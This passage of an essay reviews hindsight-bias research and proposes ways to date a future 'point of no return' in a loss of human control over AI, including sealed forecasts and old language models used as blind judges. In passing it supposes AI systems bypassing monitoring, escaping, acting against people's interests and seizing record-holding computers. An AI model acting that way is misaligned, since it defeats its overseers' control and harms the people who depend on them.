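Later attempts were no more successful. Pohl and Hell (1996) gave people complete information about the bias and tested them repeatedly, but this did not reduce it. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) lists other failed attempts, including rewarding people for unbiased answers and making the task more personally relevant. Almost fifty years after his own experiment, Fischhoff concluded in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* that warning people has "no discernible effect".

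There may be exceptions. Conklin's law-review article, also called *I Knew It All Along*, describes the "promising effectiveness" of an instruction designed for jurors. But one promising result doesn't outweigh so many failures, so a historian's admission of hindsight in a preface gives readers little reason to trust the dates that follow.

### Explaining the result that didn't happen

More successful methods give people something specific to do. In a 1977 study of how people judge scientific findings, Slovic and Fischhoff asked some participants who knew an experiment's result, such as a chemical's effect on a hurricane's strength, to explain how it could have turned out the opposite way. This reduced the bias but did not remove it, according to *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023).

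In *Eliminating the hindsight bias* (1988), Arkes and colleagues tried a similar method with neuropsychologists, who assess how brain damage affects thinking and behaviour. The participants read about a patient's symptoms and several possible diagnoses, such as alcohol withdrawal, brain injury and Alzheimer's disease, and learned which one was correct. Some also had to give a reason why each diagnosis might have been true. This reduced their bias but, according to Roese and Vohs, did not eliminate it.

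The participants still needed the exercise despite their professional training. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less hindsight bias among experts in their meta-analysis, but Guilbault and colleagues, who used more studies and a stricter definition of expertise, found no relation between expertise and hindsight bias.

Roese and Vohs call this method "consider the opposite" and regard it as consistently effective. Their explanation, which fits causal model theory, is that people who know an outcome tend to stop looking for causes once they find a satisfying one. Explaining a different outcome makes them reconsider the facts they had discounted and reminds them that the same circumstances could have led to a different result.

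A correction worked more completely in a study of real judges. Anderson, Jennings and colleagues (1997), in *The mitigation of hindsight bias in judges' evaluation of auditor decisions*, found that judges who knew of a bad outcome rated auditors' work more harshly than judges who had heard no outcome. One of the methods they tried essentially eliminated this difference. However, the harsher ratings may partly have reflected outcome bias, so we can't tell from the study how much of the improvement was in the judges' sense of inevitability.

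Munnich and colleagues may have removed the bias by accident. They gave 112 online workers and 166 psychology students descriptions of four studies, with or without the results. Everyone had to explain how each study might have produced a different result before rating how surprising the actual result was and how likely it was to occur again. The researchers found little hindsight bias in either group and suggested that explaining the alternative might have prevented it. This is a guess, because no group skipped the explanation, and the bias might have been weak with these materials anyway.

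The benefit might also carry over to other subjects. Munnich and colleagues describe a study by Hirt and colleagues (2004) in which people considered how a different team might win a basketball division. Those who enjoy effortful thinking became less fixed on the most obvious winner, and their later judgments about American football and television comedies improved. The exercise worked when the alternative was easy to imagine, such as a victory for another strong team.

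### Alternatives that can strengthen the bias

The instruction to "think of alternatives" can mean several things. Roese and Vohs suggest that an accountant reviewing a company's finances could imagine different decisions leading to the same results or to different ones. Both exercises discourage people from settling on one cause, but they could have opposite effects on judgments of inevitability. A historian who thinks of five other ways people might have lost control over AI could easily conclude that the loss was bound to happen one way or another. To see how it might have been avoided, the historian has to imagine people keeping control.

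Even imagining a better outcome can increase hindsight bias if it points to a single cause. An athlete who thinks "if I had trained harder, I would have won" has imagined winning, but has also explained the defeat. Roese and Vohs cite several studies in which such thoughts increased the bias. The exercise with jumbled sentences, described earlier, had the same effect. If a historian writes that a country would have kept control if only it had kept its manual operators, the loss could therefore seem more inevitable to readers, because they also know that the country let those operators go.

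The number of alternatives people look for also matters. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, gave 79 students Fischhoff's passage about the British and the Gurkhas. Some students read only the passage. Others also read that one side had won, and some of these then had to list either two or ten ways the other side could have won. All the students estimated the probability of victory for one side, and those who knew the winner had to answer as if they didn't.

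| What the students knew and did | Average probability of victory |
|---|---|
| Did not know who won | 48.3% |
| Knew who won, listed nothing | 58.2% |
| Knew who won, asked for two alternatives | 54.3% |
| Knew who won, asked for ten alternatives | 68.0% |

Asking students for ten alternatives roughly doubled the bias, from about 10 points to about 20. They listed nearly nine on average, so they had far more reasons to doubt the outcome than those who listed two, but they found the task much harder. Sanna and colleagues concluded that the students took this difficulty as a sign that there weren't many other ways the war could have ended.

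An earlier experiment with 56 students showed the same pattern in estimates of the losing side's chance of winning. Students who had to list two ways that side might have won put its chance at 44.7%, while those who had to list ten put it at 24.1%.

The evidence that two alternatives help is weaker. Students who listed two did not differ significantly from those who didn't know the winner, and Sanna and colleagues took this to mean that the exercise had reduced the bias. But the students who listed two also did not differ significantly from those who knew the winner and listed nothing. With about 20 people in each group, the experiment could detect the harm from asking for ten alternatives but not a modest benefit from asking for two.

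There is another possible explanation for the backfire. People who have to find ten ideas may end up with some bad ones, and a list padded with bad ideas is not very convincing. One student suggested assassinating the British commanders. Two further studies make it unlikely that this is the whole explanation:

- Sanna, Schwarz and Small (2002), in *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, had some people contract their brow muscles, as people do when they are concentrating, while they considered alternatives. These people rated the known outcome as more likely than people who did not contract their brows. When people furrowed their brows or listed many thoughts while considering the known outcome, they rated it as less likely.
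- Sanna and Schwarz (2003), in *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, asked people for 4 or 12 ways in which a college football game or the 2000 US presidential election might have ended differently. Asking for 12 increased the bias, unless people put the difficulty down to their own lack of knowledge. In that case, the bias tended to fall.

Difficulty in thinking of an alternative is sometimes good evidence that none existed, as when engineers who know a power grid well spend a month looking for a way it could have been saved and find none. The students had read only one paragraph about a war in Nepal, so their difficulty mostly reflected how little they knew about it.

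To date a point of no return, a historian has to rule out every action still open to people at the time. That search is long and difficult, and the historian may mistake the difficulty for a lack of options. Roese and Vohs recommend considering no more than two or three alternatives, which might prevent the backfire but is far too few to establish that nothing would have worked. It might help to ask ten people for two alternatives each and have someone else assess the combined list. The experiments suggest that each person would find this easier, but they did not test it.

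### A judge's instruction to mock jurors

Kamin and Rachlinski tested whether a short instruction from a judge could correct the bias. They gave 76 students at Stanford University a fictional case about a drawbridge in Duluth. The city had to decide whether to pay an operator $100,000 a year to watch the bridge in winter, when debris caught under it might cause a flood. A flood would cost $1 million, so paying the operator was worthwhile only if the chance of a preventable flood was above 10% a year.

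One group heard the evidence as members of a planning committee, before any flood. The others heard almost the same evidence as jurors, after the city had decided against hiring an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. These jurors had to decide whether the city was liable, based on what it could have known at the time.

| Group | What they decided | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Committee, before the flood | The city should hire an operator | 24.0% |
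| Jurors, after the flood | The city was liable for not hiring one | 57.7% |
| Jurors with extra instructions | The city was liable for not hiring one | 56.0% |

In the extra instructions, the judge reminded jurors about hindsight and told them to think of all the ways events might have gone differently. The defence lawyer also asked them to imagine that there had been no flood, and that the city had paid someone to sit in a booth all winter for nothing. None of this had a detectable effect, but with only about 25 people in each group, the figures are compatible with a true reduction of almost 30 percentage points or an increase of about 25 points.

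Kamin and Rachlinski suspected that jurors had missed the instructions or not acted on them. In the successful studies, people had to state reasons for other outcomes, but these jurors only had to listen. The same difference might explain why Fischhoff's advice to remember reasons for the wrong answer had failed. Kamin and Rachlinski suggested a verdict form that required jurors to write out the alternatives.

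The judge's wording may not have helped either. Thinking of "all the ways" the flood might not have happened would have been at least as hard as finding ten ways for the Gurkhas to win. An instruction to write down two ways the flood might not have happened would be easier to follow, and a court could check whether jurors had followed it.

### Showing people where others looked

Showing people what others were paying attention to before the outcome may also help. In an experiment reported in *Shared Visual Attention Reduces Hindsight Bias* (Wu et al., 2012), one group looked at blurred photographs and decided whether each contained a human. A second group saw the photographs unblurred and estimated how many people in the first group had thought there was a human in each. Their estimates showed hindsight bias, in a pattern that closely matched earlier data on how people judge historical events.

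The researchers also tracked everyone's eye movements. People in the second group whose gaze was more like the first group's showed less bias. This might be because people who are good at taking another point of view both look in similar places and judge more fairly. But when the researchers showed the second group where the first had looked, the bias fell. Fischhoff's 2025 retrospective likewise suggests that helping people to reconstruct past perspectives might work where warnings don't.

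For a written history, the nearest equivalent to gaze tracking would be a record of what officials read and in what order. Suppose an investigator finds a report warning that an AI system had bypassed its monitoring. The report may look impossible to miss when read on its own. If the investigator reads all 200 documents that reached the same official that week, it may be easier to see how the official overlooked it. Nobody has shown that this would work as well as gaze tracking, which also shows how long people looked at each part of a picture, while a mailing list shows only what officials received.

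### Asking again without the outcome

Most explanations of hindsight bias assume that learning an outcome changes what people know in a way they can't reverse. Part of the bias may instead come from how people understand the question. When a researcher tells people how something ended and then asks them to ignore it, they may reasonably wonder why the researcher mentioned it and decide that it must be relevant to the answer.

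An experiment with 90 people, recruited from psychology courses at Heidelberg University, tested this idea using Slovic and Fischhoff's scenarios. Everyone learned about hindsight bias at the start. For one scenario, they estimated the probability of an outcome before learning that it had happened, and again afterwards. For another, they learned the outcome before making their first estimate. They then saw that scenario without the outcome, were reminded to ignore what they had read, and estimated the probability again. About two weeks later, 64 of them made a final estimate for each scenario without being shown the outcome.

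| Order | First estimate | Second estimate | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the outcome, then with it | 49.8% | 62.8% | 63.2% |
| With the outcome, then without it | 58.9% | 49.2% | 54.2% |

People showed the usual bias while the outcome was on the page, even though they had just read about the bias. Once the outcome was no longer on the page, their average estimate fell to that of people who had never seen it. They still knew what had happened, so knowing the outcome was not enough by itself to bias their answers.

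It is less clear that the participants had recovered their earlier uncertainty. Each scenario had only two possible outcomes, and people who hadn't been told which one occurred gave the real outcome a probability of about 50% on average. Participants who realised that the researchers wanted a different answer could have produced the same average by moving their estimates towards 50%. A better test would use outcomes that uninformed people consider 20% or 80% likely.

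Two weeks later, people who had last answered without the outcome on the page still gave lower estimates than those who had last answered with it, which suggests that people's last answer affects their later ones. So an inquiry might end a day's discussion of a disaster's causes by asking its members to estimate how likely the disaster had looked, using a file that doesn't mention it. The members would still know about the disaster, so this isn't the same as using judges who have never heard of it.

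### Helping authors before they write

Correcting one reader's judgment does little about the texts everyone else reads, so Meuer, Nestler and Oeberst (2021), in *Debiasing Media Articles*, tried to help writers. They had 164 people each write an article about a dam, based on several newspaper reports. Some of the writers knew that the dam had collapsed, and some received strategies for reducing hindsight bias. Ten raters, who didn't know what each writer had been told, then judged how strongly each article suggested that a disaster was coming.

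The strategies reduced hindsight bias in both authors and their articles when authors received them before writing. They had no effect when authors received them after finishing a draft, as an encouragement to revise it. The result supports the strategies as a set, so it doesn't show which of them an author should choose.

One likely reason for the difference is that much of the bias lies in which facts an author selects. Someone revising a draft can soften a sentence such as "the collapse was only a matter of time", but nothing in the draft shows that the author left out a reassuring inspection report. Accurate additions about the risks had made the Wikipedia article on Fukushima suggestive in this way. By the end of a first draft, the author has also built a complete explanation of the collapse and may be reluctant to take it apart.

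Historians and committees of inquiry usually seek criticism once they have a draft. If these results apply to them, they should also look for evidence against inevitability while they are still choosing what to read. A reviewer who joins later could go back to the original sources and look for what is missing, but that takes much more work than commenting on the draft. The experiment didn't test reviewers who do this, and it used a handful of newspaper reports rather than an archive.

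### Which methods could correct a date

Anyone dating a point of no return most needs to correct the impression that the outcome was inevitable. Roese and Vohs quote one direct way to measure that impression, which is to ask whether people agree that "no different outcome was possible" in the circumstances, but most of the researchers discussed here measured something else.

| Method | What people judged | What this mainly measures |
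|---|---|---|
| Warning people or urging them to try harder | Whether they would have known an answer | Foreseeability |
| Explaining the opposite result | How surprising a result was and how likely it was to come up again | Inevitability, indirectly |
| Listing two or ten alternatives | What probability they would have given the winner | Inevitability or foreseeability |
| A judge's instruction | The yearly chance of a flood and the city's liability | Likelihood and blame |
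| Showing where others looked | How many other people had seen a human | Foreseeability to others |
| Removing the outcome and asking again | The probability of an outcome | Inevitability, indirectly |
| Giving authors strategies before they write | How strongly an article suggested a disaster | A mixture of impressions |

Asking people to explain the opposite result is the most promising method for dating a loss of control. It reduces the bias in judgments about what the circumstances would produce, and it acts on the causal models that make an outcome seem inevitable. Removing the outcome and asking again also changed probability judgments, but the even split between two outcomes makes this result harder to interpret. The pre-writing strategies reduced authors' overall hindsight bias, but it is unclear whether they made the collapse seem less inevitable to them.

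Warnings failed mainly on questions about what people would have known. These experiments therefore don't rule out that a warning could make an outcome seem less inevitable, though there is no particular reason to expect it. Showing people where others had looked helped them judge what those others could see. That would help an inquiry decide whether officials had missed an obvious danger, but it would be much less useful for deciding whether anything they might have done would still have worked.

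Researchers disagree about how to classify the backfire effect that listing alternatives can have. Roese and Vohs link it mainly to foreseeability, because it depends on how easy people find their own thinking. Sanna and colleagues describe it as a stronger belief that the outcome was inevitable. The students they tested gave a single probability, which could reflect either foreseeability or inevitability.

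If the students' answers did reflect inevitability, and similar shifts occurred in a process lasting years, the choice of method could change a date considerably. In the earlier example, the odds of the outcome multiply by about 1.6 each year. Shifts as large as those in the Gurkha experiment would make that outcome seem settled about 10 months too early to someone who knew how it ended, 6 months too early to someone who had also listed two alternatives, and 20 months too early to someone asked for ten. The difference between 10 and 6 months could be due to chance.

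None of these experiments asked people when an outcome became unavoidable. The closest evidence comes from the foreign policy specialists who divided the possible wars over Cuba into several kinds and saw war as possible until later in the crisis. To test whether considering other outcomes changes the date people choose, researchers could tell them how a slow crisis ended and ask them to mark the day on which it was too late. Some of them would first explain how the crisis might have ended well. Researchers would also need people who didn't know the ending to follow the crisis day by day, so that they could tell whether a later date was a correction or a new mistake.

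## Records made beforehand and judges who do not know the outcome

Someone who has listed reasons why a disaster might not have happened still knows that it did. Two other methods use judgments made without that knowledge, either written down before the outcome or given by someone who hasn't heard it.

### What a written forecast can settle

Suppose an official writes in 2030 that people have a 70% chance of keeping control over AI, and people lose control in 2034. The note shows what the official believed, or at least was willing to write. Anyone who later remembers the official as a pessimist can correct the mistake, but only by checking the note. Fischhoff and Beyth's students had written down their forecasts of Nixon's trips, and most still misremembered them when they had to recall the figures from memory.

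The note can't show whether the outcome was inevitable. The official might read it in 2035 and conclude that 70% was far too optimistic because the situation was already hopeless. That is a claim about the world in 2030, and a record of someone's beliefs can't refute it. Correcting people's memories may also leave their impressions of inevitability unchanged, since Groß and Bayen found that the two can change in opposite directions.

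Scientists keep records of this kind when they preregister a study. In 2018 Brian Nosek and colleagues gave hindsight bias as one reason to preregister. They argued that the bias makes it hard for researchers to tell a real prediction from an explanation they thought of after seeing the results (quoted in Rubin, *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*). Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues point out in *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology* that preregistration became well established even though evidence that it prevents bias was lacking.

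In *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?*, Blank, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) report what they call the first empirical test of that question. They asked 351 poster presenters at scientific conferences how expected their results seemed in hindsight. The answers had almost no correlation (−0.01) with whether the presenters had preregistered their studies.

With this many people, a strong relationship is unlikely. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.11 to 0.09. If half the presenters had preregistered, and this had removed a hindsight bias of the average size found in Christensen-Szalanski and Willham's meta-analysis, the correlation would have been about −0.17, which is outside that interval. But if only one presenter in ten had preregistered, the same benefit would have produced a correlation of about −0.10, which the interval includes.

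The main difficulty is that the presenters decided for themselves whether to preregister, which a larger sample wouldn't fix. Researchers with a well-tested theory may be more willing to commit to a prediction, and their results may actually be less surprising, which could hide a reduction in bias. The ratings also describe only how expected the results seemed afterwards, and a presenter who calls a result "expected" may be remembering correctly. The study's project page, *Preregistration and hindsight bias*, nevertheless describes preregistration as "unrelated to hindsight bias", a stronger claim than the ratings support.

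Blank and colleagues suggest that researchers have overestimated how general hindsight bias is. If presenters show little of it about their own results, preregistration had little to reduce. Either way, the study doesn't show that written forecasts are useless. A preregistration usually states a hypothesis and a plan, so a researcher who is 55% confident and one who is 95% confident might file the same document. A record meant to preserve uncertainty therefore needs to include a probability.

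### Doctors who did not know how the case ended

Hospitals often review cases that went badly, and the reviewers usually know the outcome. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, tested how much this knowledge affects judgment. They gave 191 Dutch doctors, mostly emergency physicians, descriptions of four cases. For each case, the doctors were randomly assigned to read that the patient had done well, that the patient had done badly, or nothing about the outcome. They then judged whether the care had been adequate and estimated how likely a bad outcome had been.

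| Case | Rated care adequate, outcome unknown | Rated care adequate, bad outcome known | Estimated chance of bad outcome, outcome unknown | Estimated chance of bad outcome, bad outcome known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headache | No clear difference | No clear difference | 6.6% | 8.0% |
| Abdominal pain | 84% | 44% | 14.9% | 32.4% |
| Trauma | 31% | 9% | 32.1% | 43.5% |
| Chest pain | 8% | 5% | 49.2% | 62.2% |

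The last two columns are the better measure of creeping determinism, because a doctor may condemn the care simply for ending badly. Knowing of the bad outcome multiplied the odds doctors gave it by about 2.7 in the abdominal case, 1.7 in the chest pain case and 1.6 in the trauma case. These multiples are within the range Fischhoff found among students reading about a colonial war, although the doctors were judging situations from their own work. The small rise in the headache case could be due to chance.

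Doctors who didn't know the outcome still criticized poor care. In the chest pain case, where the researchers had designed the care to be poor, only 8% of them called it adequate. The outcome mattered most in the abdominal case, where the researchers had designed the care to be good. An inquiry that used such judges could therefore still find fault, and companies accused of negligence would find it harder to dismiss its criticism as hindsight.

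*Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?* reports a similar effect on marks. In the study, 62 doctors who supervise trainees scored trainees' decisions in six cases that differed only in the final sentence. The average score was 5.25 out of 10 when the patient did badly and 6.26 when the patient did well, with 5 or less meaning insufficient. Because no version left out the ending, the study can't show whether bad endings lowered the marks or good endings raised them.

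Some reviewers can't avoid learning the outcome, for instance in a lawsuit over an injured baby. *Beyond Individual Fault* proposes that they first reconstruct what doctors knew, how uncertain it was and what alternatives they had, and only then ask whether anyone departed from good practice. This separates what was wrong with the patient from what doctors could have detected. But knowing about the injury may still affect which facts reviewers include.

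### Removing the ending from the evidence

Deleting the outcome from a summary doesn't make it neutral. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) showed this for emergency hospital admissions in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*. Developers often test AI systems on case descriptions written from hospital discharge notes, after the diagnosis was known. Zhu, Li and Mao compared these with descriptions based mainly on what staff had recorded when the patient arrived.

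Four language models chose the right diagnosis from a list of 50 groups in 25.4% of cases when they read the arrival records, 39.7% with the rewritten summaries and 45.3% with the histories from the discharge notes. When the researchers deleted words naming the diagnosis from every version, the figures fell to 21.4%, 36.1% and 41.7%, but the gaps stayed about the same. The pattern also appeared in another 1,091 patients.

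These gaps are an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. The arrival records don't include the conversation in which a doctor asks about symptoms, so the later texts may contain useful facts that the doctor had at the time. But deleting the name of a disease still leaves many other clues, such as the symptoms that an author thought worth including. Wikipedia editors produced a similar effect when they added accurate facts about reactor risks after Fukushima.

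An inquiry into a loss of control over AI should give its judges documents from the time. If it gave them a historian's later account of 2030 with the outcome removed, the account would still contain the facts that the historian chose because of that outcome.

### A language model that stopped learning before the event

After a loss of control that everybody has heard about, an inquiry couldn't find well-informed adults who don't know the outcome. A language model might serve as the judge instead. Models learn from text collected up to a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff, so a model trained only on text from 2030 or earlier can't have learned what happened in 2034. The inquiry could give it documents from 2030 and ask how likely people were to keep control.

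A language model used as a blind judge would have to be an old one, because telling a newer model to forget later events doesn't work reliably. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only knowledge from before January 2023. Some of the events had happened before the models' training ended, and the models forecast these much better than events they couldn't have read about. The instruction removed 48% of this advantage.

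Harder questions don't seem to explain the rest. On questions about late 2024, a model whose training covered those months made clearly better forecasts than one whose training didn't, although the two did about equally well on events that neither model's training covered. The instruction worked worst for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the training data included so much about those events. A loss of control over AI would probably attract even more coverage.

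Checking a model's written reasoning wouldn't solve this. Among models trained to reason at length, almost 99% of the reasoning contained no reference to later events, yet these models kept a larger advantage than the others. An inquiry could therefore read a careful argument that mentions nothing after 2030 and still get a probability that depends on events in 2034.

Models can also overcorrect. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, told models how 90 everyday situations had turned out, then asked them to set the outcome aside. In four of the model settings tested, models gave the known outcome a slightly lower probability than they did when they hadn't been told it. These results may differ from Li's because the outcome was given in one sentence of the question, which is easier to identify and discount than knowledge from millions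 of pages of training text.

Longer files may cause more difficulty. Matsuura and colleagues (2026) studied how models judge clinical timelines, which record a patient's illness and treatment in order. According to Nakayashiki's summary in *Lessons from Luck* (2026), showing models the complete timeline shifted their judgments in a way that suggests hindsight bias. So an inquiry should end each file at the date in question, instead of providing the whole history and telling the model to ignore what came later.

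### Asking a copy that has not seen the information

A language model can come close to consulting a version of itself that never learned something, which people can't do. Christian and Mazor (2026) tested this in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, using decisions such as whether to approve a loan. They first compared two models' answers with and without the applicant's race and gender, then told the models to ignore those details or to answer as if they didn't know them.

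These instructions reduced some of the average differences between groups but moved individual answers further from the ones the models gave without the details. GPT-4.1's answers differed from the ones it gave without the details by an average of 3.85 in log-odds when it had no instruction, and by 9.24 when it was told to answer as if it didn't know the details.

The researchers then let each model send a question to a fresh copy of itself, which could see only the text it received. In this method, called self-blinding, the model could remove the race and gender from the question and use the copy's answer. If the model removes those details properly, they can't influence the copy. But when told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in a third of its messages to the copy, and it used the copy in only 24% of cases.

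The models mostly accepted the copy's answer but sometimes overruled it. These cases are informative because the model had an answer produced without the biasing details and still gave a different one.

Self-blinding can remove information from the question, but not from what the model learned in training. If a 2036 model was trained on thousands of accounts of a loss of control in 2034, so was its fresh copy. The method would be useful for a 2030 model that had accidentally received a later document, because its fresh copy would not have that document.

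### Testing what a model already knows

An inquiry would also need to check that an old model really doesn't know about later events. Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, describes a test of this kind, using economic history. A model receives American economic figures as they stood in a particular month and suggests eight trading ideas, each with a direction. Jia varies only the information about the date:

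- One version includes the date and other details that identify the period.
- Another includes the date but leaves out those details.
- A third leaves out both.
- A fourth gives a false date, five and a half years from the true one.

Jia measures how much more often the model predicts falls in months of crisis, such as September 2008, than in calm months. If adding the date to the same figures increases this difference, the model must be using something it remembers about the period. In the test with false dates, the difference for Claude Haiku 4.5 was 49.5 percentage points larger when Jia sorted its answers by the false dates than by the true ones. The model was responding to the reputation of the month it was given, even though the figures came from a different one.

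Two memory tests accompany these comparisons. In one, the model has to infer the date from the figures. In the other, it is given only a date and asked, usually 20 times, to recall which way the market went. The month after which such recall almost disappears is the measured cutoff for that task.

Of the 15 models tested, all six from 2026 and four of the five from 2025 showed an effect of the date, but none of the three from 2024 that Jia could measure did. Removing the date isn't always enough, because the other details affected GPT-5.4-mini even more than the date did. Models can also react to a date they couldn't have worked out. Qwen3.6-27B identified the year in only 9% of months without a date, but adding the date still widened its difference between crisis and calm months by 19.3 points.

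Of seven models whose companies had published a cutoff date, five had an earlier measured cutoff, by up to eight months, one matched, and one was a month later. The later of the two dates is safer for choosing a judge, because a model may be unable to recall how markets moved in the last months of its training data and still have learned something from those months that affects its judgment.

Jia also found that the result for one model changed considerably when its numbers were stored at a different precision. Anyone preserving a model as a future judge would therefore have to keep the exact version and settings. The test would also need adapting, since remembering a stock-market crash is different from remembering a loss of control over AI.

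Another option is to train models only on text from before a set date, as Yan and Tang do in *DatedGPT*. They cite a case that shows why the cutoff matters. A model predicting companies' risks for 2020 from discussions held in 2019 mentioned "COVID-19" in 6.8% of its answers, although the disease did not have that name in 2019.

A model that doesn't know the outcome might still give poor estimates, or its developer might have trained it to be reassuring about AI. If AI systems had come to act against people's interests, a model from a few years earlier might itself be untrustworthy. An inquiry would need to use models from several developers and compare their answers with estimates people made at the time.

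### Sealed estimates and dated files

Nobody has tried to combine these methods to date a loss of control, but the following procedure would be possible:

1. Before starting, the organisers define control, say who has to keep it, and fix the wording of two questions. How likely would people be to keep control for the next ten years if governments and companies took the best course still open to them? How likely are people to keep it, given what governments and companies will probably do?
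2. At the end of each quarter, about 40 people with different views and expertise answer both questions without consulting one another. They also list the actions that they think could still work.
3. The organisers seal the answers in a form that nobody can later change without being noticed.
4. On the same day, archivists close a file of evidence, using rules for selecting documents that they wrote in advance.
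5. After the outcome, raters who don't know it read the files and answer the same questions.
6. The organisers publish both sets of estimates as curves over time, including how far people disagreed.

Asking both questions helps distinguish a lack of options from an unwillingness to use them. Someone who puts the chance of keeping control at 70% under the best course of action and 20% under the likely one thinks that people probably still could keep control but probably wouldn't take the necessary steps. Only the estimate for the best course bears on whether the point of no return has passed.

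The organisers could seal an estimate by publishing a cryptographic hash of the file that contains it. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from the file. Any change to the file would produce a different string, but the string doesn't reveal the contents. The file should include some random text, because otherwise someone could try every answer from 0% to 100% until one produced the published string. Nakayashiki used a similar method in October 2026, publicly depositing the complete plan for an experiment and recording its hash in the Bitcoin ledger before collecting the main data.

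A hash proves that a file existed by a certain date, but not that it was the only forecast its author made. Someone could hash ten contradictory forecasts and later reveal only the one that came true. To prevent this, the organisers would have to publish a list of everyone who submitted an estimate each quarter and reveal all the estimates together.

The raters also need protection from indirect clues. Asking them when people lost control would reveal that people had lost it, so the organisers should mix in files about countries or industries where people kept control. Each rater should read only one file, because someone who had read a file from 2033 would know, when rating an earlier one, that certain things hadn't happened by 2033. As a check, every document could carry a random code, as in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), a study of medical AI. A rater who cites a code from a later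 file must have seen evidence they weren't supposed to have.

Finally, a group of historians who know the outcome could read the same files and answer the first question as if they did not know it. The difference between their answers and the other raters' would measure the hindsight bias for this event, so nobody would have to assume it was as large as in Fischhoff's experiments.

The invented figures below show how the results might look. They assume that the raters agree with the original panel and that knowing the outcome multiplies the odds the historians assign to a loss of control by 1.96.

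| End of | Panel's median chance of keeping control | Range covering the middle half of the panel | Historians' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2030 | 40% | 20–60% | 25% |
| March 2031 | 30% | 12–50% | 18% |
| June 2031 | 20% | 8–35% | 11% |
| September 2031 | 14% | 5–25% | 8% |
| December 2031 | 9% | 3–18% | 5% |
| March 2032 | 6% | 2–9% | 3% |

If writers treat control as practically lost once the chance of keeping it falls below 10%, the panel's median gives December 2031 and the historians' median gives September 2031. But the lower end of the panel's range falls below 10% in June 2031, and the upper end only in March 2032. Informed people at the time therefore differed by nine months, three times the shift caused by hindsight. Publishing only the median would make the date look more precise than it is. A panel of 400 would give a more stable median without making its members agree.

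### Where the procedure could fail

People would still decide what goes into the files. Archivists in 2030 might keep every report about escaped models and throw away the staffing records that later prove decisive. Rules written in advance would stop them from choosing documents to fit the outcome, but the assumptions of their time would still affect what they kept. A random sample of ordinary documents might preserve some evidence that nobody yet considers important.

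The panel's membership could also change. If the most worried members resign, the median estimate of the chance of keeping control will rise even though nobody has become more optimistic. The organisers could detect this by publishing a separate curve for members who answered in every quarter.

Some of the best evidence would be secret. In November 2026, for example, outsiders learned of worrying tests on unreleased models only because employees talked to a journalist. A panel that relied on published documents would not have known about those tests until then. Companies could let a few employees submit sealed estimates based on internal evidence, which would provide a second curve. But a court might order the organisers to unseal the estimates, so employees might write something reassuring or refuse to take part.

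Even complete and honest estimates would measure only what people believed. Forecasters underestimated AI progress before 2026, and a later panel might make the same mistake about how long people had left to act. It could give a 60% chance of keeping control when the last workable option had already gone. Panel members could show how reliable they are by also forecasting events that will soon be settled, such as whether a named system will pass its next shutdown test. But success with those forecasts wouldn't prove that they were right about the chance of keeping control.

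New discoveries could improve the date without reintroducing hindsight. Suppose engineers find, as in the earlier power-grid example, that the backup controls had never worked. The organisers could add this finding to the 2030 file and give it to new raters who still don't know the outcome. If the new raters' median is 15%, down from the earlier raters' 60%, the discovery itself justifies an earlier date. The drop might be slightly too large, because the new raters could guess that someone investigated the controls after something had gone wrong.

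The records might also not survive. AI systems acting against people's interests might control the computers that hold them. A hash can show that a file has changed, but it can't restore the original. Paper copies in several countries would be harder to destroy. Preserving an old language model would be more difficult, since people would need suitable computers to run it and enough control over those computers to trust its answers.
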